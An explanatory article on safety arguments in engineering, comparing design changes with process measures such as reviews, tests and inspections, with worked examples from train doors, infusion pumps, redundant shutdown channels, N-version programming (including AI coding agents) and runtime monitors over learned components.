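# Design changes and process measures in safety arguments: how reviews, tests, verification and maintenance complement redesign

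## What a safety argument is and the two kinds of measure it can rest on

A safety argument, also called a safety case, is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety arguments to support large decisions, such as whether to build a chemical plant, put a new train into service or release software that steers a car. The practice first became established in energy, petrochemicals and transport. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same definition to the most capable AI models.

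A safety argument rests mainly on two kinds of measure. A design change alters the product so that a hazard disappears, becomes less likely or does less harm. A process measure is a required activity in building, checking or maintaining the product, such as a review, a test or an inspection. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, call these "two commonly used lines of argumentation" and use the process measures to complement the design changes.

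### Hazards, claims and evidence

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a train moving off with a door open. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, a definition that Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* takes from IEC 61511, a standard for the process industries. A system fails when it stops doing its job within the specified limits, but it can also cause harm without failing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from automated driving. An ordinary requirement is that the car moves into the right lane for its next turn. A safety requirement is that it never crosses a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the ordinary requirement every time and still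 endanger other road users by violating the safety requirement.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something on record that a reader can check, such as a test report, a proof or an inspection sheet. The argument connects them by supporting each claim with smaller claims, and the smallest claims with evidence. Some writers reserve the term "safety case" for the argument together with all the documents it refers to, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) does for automated vehicles. The distinction matters because a folder of test reports is not an argument until someone has written down what each report is supposed to show.

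Gleirscher and Carlan work through a simplified controller for a train door. One hazardous event is that the train departs with the doors open, and one failure mode (a way in which a part can go wrong) is that the controller calculates the wrong door position. Against this failure mode they set two design changes, more robust sensors and a fault-detection function that notices inconsistent data. They add one process measure, a check during assembly that the wiring and the sensors are correct. Cut down to five lines, an argument along these lines might run:

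1. Claim: the risk that the train departs with a door open because of a miscalculated door position is acceptably low.
2. Reasoning: the claim holds if the controller catches bad position data and if the sensors that supply the data are correctly installed.
3. Smaller claim: the controller detects inconsistent position data.
4. Smaller claim: the sensors on every door are correctly wired and fitted.
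5. Evidence: a test report on the fault detection supports line 3, and signed inspection sheets support line 4.

Lines 3 and 4 depend on each other. Comparing two readings can't reveal a sensor fault if a fitter has connected both inputs to the same sensor, and correct wiring doesn't protect against a sensor that breaks later.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, defines the notation. It calls claims goals and draws them as rectangles, so the door argument has a rectangle at the top for line 1. An arrow with a solid head runs down to a parallelogram holding line 2, the strategy. Two more solid-headed arrows lead from there to rectangles for lines 3 and 4. Below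 each of these is a circle, called a solution, that refers to the test report or the inspection sheets. Arrows with hollow heads point sideways to the conditions under which the argument holds. One leads from the top rectangle to a box of context naming the type of train and its service, and another from the parallelogram to an oval marked "A", for assumption, with the text "the hazard analysis has found every credible cause of a miscalculated position".

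The diagram must not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped. A reviewer short of time is better off starting with the diamonds and the ovals marked "A", because nothing in the diagram supports them. SCSC states that the notation records what an author asserts but does not establish that it is true.

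### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

Which measure helps depends on how the product can go wrong. A random hardware failure is the breakdown of a physical part at an unpredictable time. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of many relays and use it in calculations. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, code or training that causes failure whenever certain conditions occur. The international definitions in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon for the drilling industry, give the probability of failure under those conditions as 1. An engineer can therefore reproduce the failure at will, and repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place. For example, reinstalling a faulty program brings the fault back, whereas replacing a worn relay with a new one fixes the problem.

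Software has only systematic faults because, as Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification*, "software is nothing but design". Code does not corrode or wear out, and every copy has the same mistakes. The hardware running it can still fail at random, for instance when a stray particle flips a bit in memory, but that is a hardware failure. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, likewise covers both random and systematic failures for hardware but only systematic failures for software, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

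A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that an algorithm has fitted to data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) lists the new places where mistakes can enter, which are the structure of the network, the learning algorithm and the training set, and finds that such faults still appear as a wrong output for some input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A bear on grass is then a triggering condition in every copy of the model. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) concludes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, that if software faults are systematic, so are all the faults of a machine-learning system, although the standard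 does not say this explicitly.

Against this, the *White Paper* also holds that all machine-learning modelling is stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. Chance does play a part, since a second training run from a different random starting point yields a different model, and a language model picks its words by a weighted draw. But the weights stay fixed once training stops, so the model does not wear out, and every copy in service draws with the same odds. The remaining chance lies in the draw and in which inputs arrive, so a measured error rate measures the model's performance on a particular mix of inputs. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital that makes more errors elsewhere because the mix of patients is very different. Khlaaf concludes that techniques designed for random failures are unsuitable for software and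 for models. That seems right for techniques that start from the failure rates of parts, but it leaves open how much an engineer can learn by running a model on many representative inputs.

A second relay protects against the first one sticking, but a second copy of the same program fails on the same input as the first. To protect against systematic faults like this, a design change has to add a different kind of safeguard, such as a simple limit on the output, and a process measure has to find the mistake before the product ships.

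### Three distinctions that people confuse

Disputes about "product versus process" tend to get confused because the phrase can refer to what engineers do, the evidence they can give for it, or how a regulator writes the rules.

Engineers either make a design change or carry out a process measure. Adding fault detection to the door controller is a design change, and checking the wiring is a process measure. The check is still a process measure if the inspector finds a crossed cable and a fitter corrects it, because the correction makes that one door match the drawings without changing the design.

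A safety argument can rest on evidence about the product or about the process that produced it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts test results and formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about the software, as product evidence. The developers' qualifications and their adherence to coding rules are process evidence. Nelson (2004), in *Product-oriented Software Certification Process for Software Synthesis*, a NASA report, illustrates the difference with a fire door, which a certifier tests by holding a torch to a door built to the specification. Software certifiers have traditionally reviewed documents instead, to see whether competent people worked under adequate checks. Nelson treats the torch test as proof that the door is fireproof, but this overstates what the test shows. The customer buys a different door from the one tested, so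 the result applies only if the factory builds both alike, and showing that takes process evidence.

Regulators write prescriptive or goal-based standards. A prescriptive standard names the methods or features that a developer must use, while a goal-based one states what the developer must achieve and lets the developer choose how. This choice is independent of the other two. Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, classes both rules about product features and rules about development processes as "prescriptive". A goal-based standard can likewise consist largely of goals for the process. For example, Rushby describes the aviation software guideline DO-178B as based on objectives, and many of those objectives concern reviews, tests and documents.

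Process measures, product evidence and process evidence are easy to confuse, because a unit test can involve all three. A unit test runs one small part of a program in isolation and compares the result with an expected one. In the door controller, for example, it could check the routine that turns sensor pulses into a position. A rule that every such routine must have a unit test is a process measure. The result, that the routine converted 400 pulses to "fully closed" as expected, is product evidence. A record that someone other than the programmer wrote the test is process evidence. A prescriptive standard might specifically require unit tests, whereas under a goal-based one the developer might offer a mathematical proof of the routine instead. A company that writes "we carried out unit tests" has reported only an activity, and the reader still needs to see which inputs the tests covered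 and what the results were.

### Verification, validation and integrity levels

Verification is checking that a product meets its stated requirements, by review, analysis, proof or test. Validation is checking that the requirements and the finished system meet the real need in actual use. The National Academies use the engineers' shorthand, in which verification checks whether the system was built correctly and validation checks whether it was the right system to build. The door controller could pass every test against its requirements and still fail validation if those requirements left out passengers' need to open the door by hand in an emergency.

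A function's integrity level is a grade based on the risk it carries, and it determines how strict the function's development and checking must be. The best-known scale, defined in IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, meaning when the function is needed.

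| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

To see how a function gets its level, suppose that a tank would burst from excess pressure once in 10 years without intervention, and that the operator can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most (1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002 of demands, or 1 in 500, which falls in the band for SIL 2. The level determines which development and checking techniques the standard calls for.

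IEC accepts no target failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand for a single safety system, because it considers that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. For functions that work continuously, the corresponding limit is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, yet it lets a developer claim the target figure after meeting all the requirements of the standard. That inference crosses what Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call a "large inductive gap".

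These definitions come from the second edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the complete third edition, and IEC had the final text of the software part by June 2026. IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions, which has the same title, includes artificial intelligence as a class of software technology for the first time.

### Where the two lines of argument came from

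In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following specific rules for the product's design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recounts that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without ever assessing its own system as a whole. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces this history back to the fire at the British Windscale reactor in the late 1950s and the regulations that followed. By the 1970s there was a "structured safety case", which, according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), had to explain how the design and the checks and tests made during development combine to ensure safety. The modern safety argument has therefore included both design and process measures from the beginning. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes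 the wider shift in Europe, where regulators moved from requiring compliance with prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to make their own safety arguments.

Process measures owe much of their importance in safety arguments to software. Engineers could not measure wear in software or look up its failure rates, so standards set requirements for how people did the work. The first DO-178 for aircraft software appeared in 1982, and the first edition of the IEC 61508 definitions followed in 1998. IEC attributes the 61508 requirements against systematic faults to experience and judgement in industry. Some engineers think standards now rely too much on process. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue that software certifiers should work like certifiers of baby walkers, who run precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes on the product itself. Hawkins,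 Richardson and Kelly see the opposite problem in *Using Process Models in System Assurance*. They write that safety arguments often concentrate on the technical properties of a system and neglect the process that produced it.

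## Deciding whether a hazard calls for a design change, a process measure or both

Engineers choose safety measures one hazard at a time. They identify the hazard's causes, list measures that could deal with each cause and choose among them. They then state a claim about what the chosen measures achieve, gather evidence for it and estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures are in place. If the residual risk is too high, they go back to the list of measures.

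Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through such a chain for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Their figures are illustrative. In outline, the chain runs as follows:

1. Hazard: on an ordinary road close to a motorway, the car offers hands-off steering. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.
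2. Cause: the perception model places the car on the motorway, possibly because of a flaw in what it learned.
3. Candidate measures: different kinds of sensor, a fallback for when the model is unsure, daily map updates, and tests on rare and difficult cases.
4. Choice: the car combines GPS, camera and radar. If the model's confidence that the car is on a permitted road falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
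5. Claim: the model misjudges the road at most once in ten hours of driving.
6. Evidence: results from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
7. Residual risk: the estimated rate of undesired events, such as collisions, set against a limit of one per million kilometres. If the rate is too high, engineers tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

The claim allows one misjudgement per ten hours of driving, or 1,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour, while the limit on residual risk allows one undesired event per million kilometres. The argument therefore also needs a reason to believe that at most one misjudgement in a thousand leads to an undesired event. The confidence threshold provides only part of that reason, because it does not catch misjudgements the model makes with high confidence.

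### The order of precedence

When several measures could deal with a hazard, engineers prefer some kinds to others. The best-known ranking is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The department's current edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with amendments. According to slides by DeLuca, a working group has been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt civilian standards instead.

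The department ranks five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness. For a workshop that cleans metal parts in a bath of flammable solvent, they might look like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material. The workshop switches to a water-based cleaner.
2. Alter the design so that an accident becomes less likely or less severe. The bath holds one litre of solvent instead of fifty.
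3. Add a safety device that interrupts the accident. An automatic extinguisher hangs over the bath.
4. Add a device that warns people. An alarm sounds when vapour builds up.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The workshop bans smoking and hands out fireproof gloves.

Engineers move down the list when a higher-ranked kind of measure is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough, and they often use several kinds together. Cost, schedule and performance all affect what is feasible.

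One reason for the order is that the measures at the bottom work only if people follow them every time. According to the University of Washington's *7500 Module 4 Hazard Prevention*, a training text on workplace safety, procedures and training cost less than engineered controls and are generally faster to introduce, but do not protect workers when people fail to follow them.

Another reason is the way the Department of Defense grades risk. Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability, and a matrix converts the pair into a grade. A hazard that could kill someone is graded "serious" if an accident is remote, and still "medium" if one is improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. Procedures and training mostly make accidents rarer and do little to reduce their severity, so even the best can't bring a potentially fatal hazard below "medium". To get a lower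 grade, engineers have to eliminate the hazard or change the design until the worst outcome is negligible. The department also rules out the grade "eliminated" for any hazard that people control only by training, warnings or protective equipment. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, it tells engineers to avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

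Makers of medical devices follow a similar three-step order, described in BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of these devices. The manufacturer first tries to make the device inherently safe, for example by designing a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Warnings, instructions and training come last. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable and further measures are impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

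The two orders differ on some points. ISO 14971 ranks an alarm equally with a barrier, as a protective measure, whereas MIL-STD-882E ranks it below a barrier. The first two steps in ISO 14971 cover the manufacturing process as well as the device, and the guidance on the standard (ISO, 2020) treats risk control in manufacturing under its own heading. A factory that changes its process so that contamination cannot occur has therefore taken the most preferred kind of measure, even though the device's design stays the same.

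### Why reviews and tests have no rank of their own

The order is not a ranking of design changes above process measures, although workplace guides can make it look like one. For example, *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025) lists equipment inspections, preventive maintenance and checklists as procedures, in the same low category as training and warning signs. That category suits an inspection that is itself the protection, such as a worker checking a hoist rope for broken strands each morning. But if the hoist also has a cut-out that stops it from lifting too much, and a technician tests the cut-out every month, the test is part of what makes the cut-out a good safety device, so it makes no sense to rank the test below the cut-out.

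Every kind of measure needs these checks. The Department of Defense requires engineers to verify that each selected measure is in place and to validate that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. BSI describes the same two checks for medical devices. Even elimination needs them. In the solvent workshop, somebody has to confirm that the purchasing department ordered the water-based cleaner and that it gets the parts clean, because the workers will fetch the old solvent from the cupboard if it doesn't. A smoking ban, at the other end of the order, also needs someone to check that it is working, by looking for cigarette ends.

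The order also leaves open how much of a measure is enough. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the military standard for giving little detail on which mitigation strategy suits which level of risk. For software, the Department of Defense answers part of this question separately. Engineers grade each software function by the severity of the accidents it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the system. The grade, much like an integrity level, determines how deep and broad the analysis and testing must be. A design change can therefore reduce the checking a function needs, for instance by requiring a human to approve the software's actions.

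### The rule for road vehicles with AI

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) gives the clearest rule on combining design changes with process measures. It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles. One clause deals with both architectural measures, which are design changes such as a fallback for when the model's confidence is low, and development measures, which concern how people build and train the model. The developer may choose either or both, and must argue that the chosen combination is effective.

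Design changes and process measures can be hard to tell apart when the product is a trained model. Engineers who collect more night-time pictures of stop signs and retrain a detector on them have made a design change, because retraining alters the detector's weights. A rule that someone must check every dataset for night-time pictures before training is a process measure. A single finding can call for both. Abbaspour and colleagues write that a safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 may lead to improvements in the model's design, the dataset, the safety requirements and the development process.

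Their hands-off steering example also shows why the developer has to look beyond broken parts and faulty code. A conventional hazard analysis gave the function no integrity level because the driver is responsible for activating it only where it is safe. A second analysis, covering hazards that arise when a system works as built but performs too poorly, showed that the function needed further measures. A developer who stopped at the conventional analysis would have had no reason to consider either a design change or a process measure.

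Developers must argue for the combination of measures because measures can interfere with each other. Suppose the developers of the hands-off system retrain the model on thousands of pictures of roads beside motorways. The model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also become more confident in the ones that remain. The car would then fall back less often when it should. Separate evidence that the retraining reduced errors and that the fallback works below 0.80 would miss this, so the developers need to test the retrained model and the fallback together.

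ISO has listed the document as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, and it has abandoned two preliminary projects for successors, numbered 8800-1 and 8800-2. The 2024 text remains the published edition.

In June 2026, makers of medical devices got a comparable document, ISO/TS 24971-2, which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. NSF, which advises manufacturers, considers its most useful part to be a 15-row table that links hazards such as overfitting and biased data to possible risk controls (*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, 2026). NSF also finds that the guidance identifies what to worry about but rarely how much or how to measure it. The document does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

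### Criteria for choosing

If engineers know the cause of a hazard and can remove it, they should usually change the design. When nobody knows the cause, a measure aimed at one suspected cause may miss the real one. In the train-door example, bad position data could come from a broken sensor or from crossed wires, and a more robust sensor would not fix crossed wires. Limiting what the system can do is safer because it works whatever the cause. For example, if a motor controller sometimes restarts for no apparent reason, a brake that engages whenever the controller stops sending signals protects people while engineers keep looking for the cause.

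The choice also depends on whether the fault is random or systematic. Engineers can replace a part before it is likely to wear out, but a systematic fault stays until somebody finds the mistake and changes the design. A developer who finds one wrong conversion from pounds to kilograms should also review the program's other conversions, since the same misunderstanding may have caused other mistakes.

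A measure supports a safety argument better if someone can check its result, which requires a precise claim. Abbaspour and colleagues require that their model classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The model produces at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 false ones in that time, so a test team that checked only the percentage could pass a model that far exceeds the second limit.

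Late in a project, procedures and warnings are tempting because they are quick, while a design change can force the team to repeat tests. The disruption can be greater with AI. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution, warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can harm its integrity, especially when changes become necessary during development or in service. Late retraining is therefore a design change that needs a full set of checks, even if the computing takes only one night. A temporary procedure can be a reasonable answer if the company sets a date for the design change that will replace it. Without a date, the procedure tends to become permanent, leaving the hazard controlled by the lowest-ranked kind of measure.

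A safety measure may itself add hazards. The *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet* gives examples from a warehouse with forklift trucks. Mirrors at blind corners help drivers see pedestrians, but maintenance workers have to climb ladders to clean them. Reversing alarms add to the noise, and workers who hear them all day stop paying attention to them. Process measures can add hazards too, since a technician who opens a machine every week to inspect it may sometimes put it back together wrongly. BSI therefore lists a check that the chosen measures neither introduce new risks nor affect existing ones.

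### Four hazards of an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. The table applies the criteria to four hazards of an invented pump.

| Hazard and cause | Design change | Process measure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bag runs into the patient because a nurse took the tube out of the pump with its clamp open | A clamp in the pump that closes by itself when the door opens | Engineers test the clamp on every approved tube, with the bag at its greatest height | The clamp breaks, or a nurse uses an unapproved tube |
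| Tenfold overdose because a nurse typed 50 instead of 5.0 | The pump refuses rates above a limit for each drug | A pharmacist checks the limits, and nurses try out the keypad in realistic trials | Wrong rates below the limit |
| Overdose because the program miscalculates the dose for patients weighed in pounds | Corrected code, and a separate circuit that limits the motor's speed | Programmers review every conversion and write unit tests for each unit of weight | Errors too small to reach the speed limit |
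| The pump stops while porters move the patient, because the battery has aged | An alarm when 30 minutes of charge remain | Technicians measure the battery's capacity every year and replace it every two years | The battery fails between tests, or nobody nearby can help |

The safety argument for the open clamp relies mainly on the design change, because the cause is known, nurses will keep forgetting to close it, and engineers can show in a bench test that the automatic clamp stops the flow. For the battery, the argument relies mainly on yearly measurement and replacement, because ageing is not a design error and a bigger battery would age too. The alarm only gives staff time to find a socket.

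The miscalculated dose needs both a design change and process measures because neither covers the whole problem. Correcting the code removes the known mistake, the reviews and unit tests are used to find similar ones, and the speed limit protects against large errors that everyone missed.

The limit on typed rates could add a hazard. A patient in an emergency may need more than the usual maximum and could die if the pump blocks the higher rate. If the manufacturer lets doctors override the limit, staff may get used to overriding it. The trials with nurses therefore have to include cases in which the high dose is correct.

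### Two common errors

Companies sometimes respond to a design flaw with more testing. Suppose that, before the pump has any limit on typed rates, nurses in a trial enter a tenfold overdose once in every 2,000 entries. A hospital that makes 40,000 entries a year can expect about 20 overdoses. If the manufacturer then runs a trial three times as large, it gets a more precise estimate of the same error rate, but the hospital can still expect about 20 overdoses a year. More testing is useful when nobody knows whether a flaw exists or how often it causes trouble. Once both are known, only a change to the pump or to the way nurses work with it will reduce the number of overdoses.

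The opposite error is to add a safety device and never verify it. Suppose nurses take the tube out with its clamp open once in 10,000 tube changes, and the supplier of the automatic clamp states that it fails once in 1,000 uses. If the two are independent, the bag runs into a patient once in 10 million changes. But nobody tried the automatic clamp on a thicker tube that the hospital uses for one change in 20, and it never closes fully on that tube. The bag then runs into a patient about once in 200,000 changes, roughly 50 times the calculated rate. The rate could be higher still if nurses who trust the automatic clamp become less careful with the one on the tube. An afternoon's test with the thicker tube would have revealed the problem. A reviewer can spot this error in a written safety argument where a supplier's data sheet is the only support for the claim that the clamp works.

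## Arguing from a design change

A safety argument can claim that a design change removes the cause of a hazard, makes failure less likely, or limits the harm a failure does. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose an electric element keeps a tank of lubricating oil warm, and a stuck thermostat could let the element heat the oil until it catches fire.

Engineers could remove the cause by replacing the element with a pipe coil carrying water at 90 °C or less, far below the temperature at which the oil's vapour can ignite. They would then need evidence for both temperatures and a reason to believe that nothing else can ignite the oil, but they would no longer need a failure rate for the thermostat. When a claim like this fails, it is usually because someone overlooked another cause, such as welding on the tank wall.

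Alternatively, engineers could make the fire less likely by adding a second thermostat that cuts the power if the first one sticks. To show that this reduces the risk, they need failure rates for both thermostats and evidence that the two will rarely fail together. Or they could contain the fire in a fireproof enclosure. They then have to work out how long the oil could feed a fire and test the enclosure for longer than that. The enclosure works whatever started the fire, but only if workers keep its door shut.

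All three claims hold only if someone carried out the change correctly. The argument about hot water fails if the fitter installed the coil but left the old element connected. No calculation about the design can rule that out, so someone has to inspect the tank. Similarly, a programmer may write a required limit in the wrong unit, and only a review, a proof or a test of the code can show that the unit is correct.

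### Redundancy and shared causes

A redundant system has two or more channels, each of which can do the job alone. Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown channels, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a loss of their common power supply or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The sum becomes:

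- Shared failures: 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000.
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.95 × 1/1,000)² = 0.09 in 100,000.
- Total: about 5.1 in 100,000, or roughly one in 20,000.

The plant is therefore about 50 times more likely to lose both channels than the first calculation suggested. Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, lowering the total only to 5.0 in 100,000. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% instead lowers it to 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers with money for one improvement should usually spend it on separating the channels, for example with different power supplies, types of sensor and technicians. Frequent inspection also matters, because an unnoticed failure leaves the plant with only one working channel.

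Even a claim of two in a million would require evidence that the channels share at most one failure in 1,000. A million test demands would produce only about 1,000 failures of each channel, too few to establish this with confidence.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how badly tests can mislead when the required failure rates are very low. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tested them for 100 years would most likely observe no joint failure. If the team concluded that the versions fail independently, it would claim a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour for a system that uses their majority vote, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

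Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated. They see no such basis for assuming that software faults are independent, because those faults come from human reasoning.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The best-known test of whether such versions fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and did not allow them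 to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

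The pairs varied widely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, so adding version 20 as a backup would have prevented none of version 8's failures. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Yet version 20 never failed together with version 9, which also came from Virginia. Knowing who wrote the programs would not have shown which pair was better.

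Some of the shared faults were subtle mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults.

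The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless. Their result still means that anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two programs in a safety argument now has to justify doing so.

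Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, regardless of the model or language.

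Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because two of their members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

Diverse AI models share errors in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

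A design that compares two channels and stops when they disagree also gives less protection if both can give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. This protects passengers whenever a fault makes the programs disagree, but if both programs wrongly choose green, the signal will show green.

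Overlap depends on the task, so engineers have to measure it on the task in question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often all of them fail together, so engineers have to count those cases directly.

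### A simple monitor over a complex component

Engineers can add a simple runtime monitor instead of a second complex channel. The monitor checks a component's outputs during operation and takes over if they break a safety rule. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends such monitors, which it calls guards, because nobody understands learned components well enough to show that they are free of faults.

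One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A learned component flies it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over near the boundary. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. If a monitor checks the position twice a second, the aircraft can travel another 10 metres between checks. The measured position may also be wrong by 5 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 65 metres before the boundary.

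The argument then needs no failure rate for the learned component, but it does need evidence that the boundary is in the right place, that the position error stays below 5 metres, that the aircraft brakes as hard as assumed even in a tailwind, and that the learned component cannot override the monitor. If the monitor relies on satellite positioning, the argument also has to cover jamming.

Monitors are harder to build for cars, because a monitor that prevents collisions has to know where other road users are, and finding them usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software variously classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never worked out their path. A monitor that checked the car's plans against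 the same data would have had the same problem.

A simpler monitor could use conventional sensors and software to brake before an obstacle. But this would address only forward collisions, which are one of many kinds of accident. Emergency braking is also abrupt, and false alarms can trigger it. Bloomfield and Rushby find neither this monitor nor the sophisticated one satisfactory, because engineers can verify the simple monitor but may not accept how it behaves, and they cannot verify the sophisticated one.

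Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguments about monitors in autonomous systems. It divides the monitor into three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and lists reasons to doubt that they work. A useful doubt to include is whether the monitor works when the main component fails. Suppose a learned detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of one in 100,000. But if most of the detector's misses happen in fog, and the monitor also misses half of those pedestrians, the true rate is about one in 2,000. Engineers should therefore test the monitor on inputs the detector gets wrong as well as on a representative sample. The argument is stronger if the monitor is simple enough that it may contain no faults.

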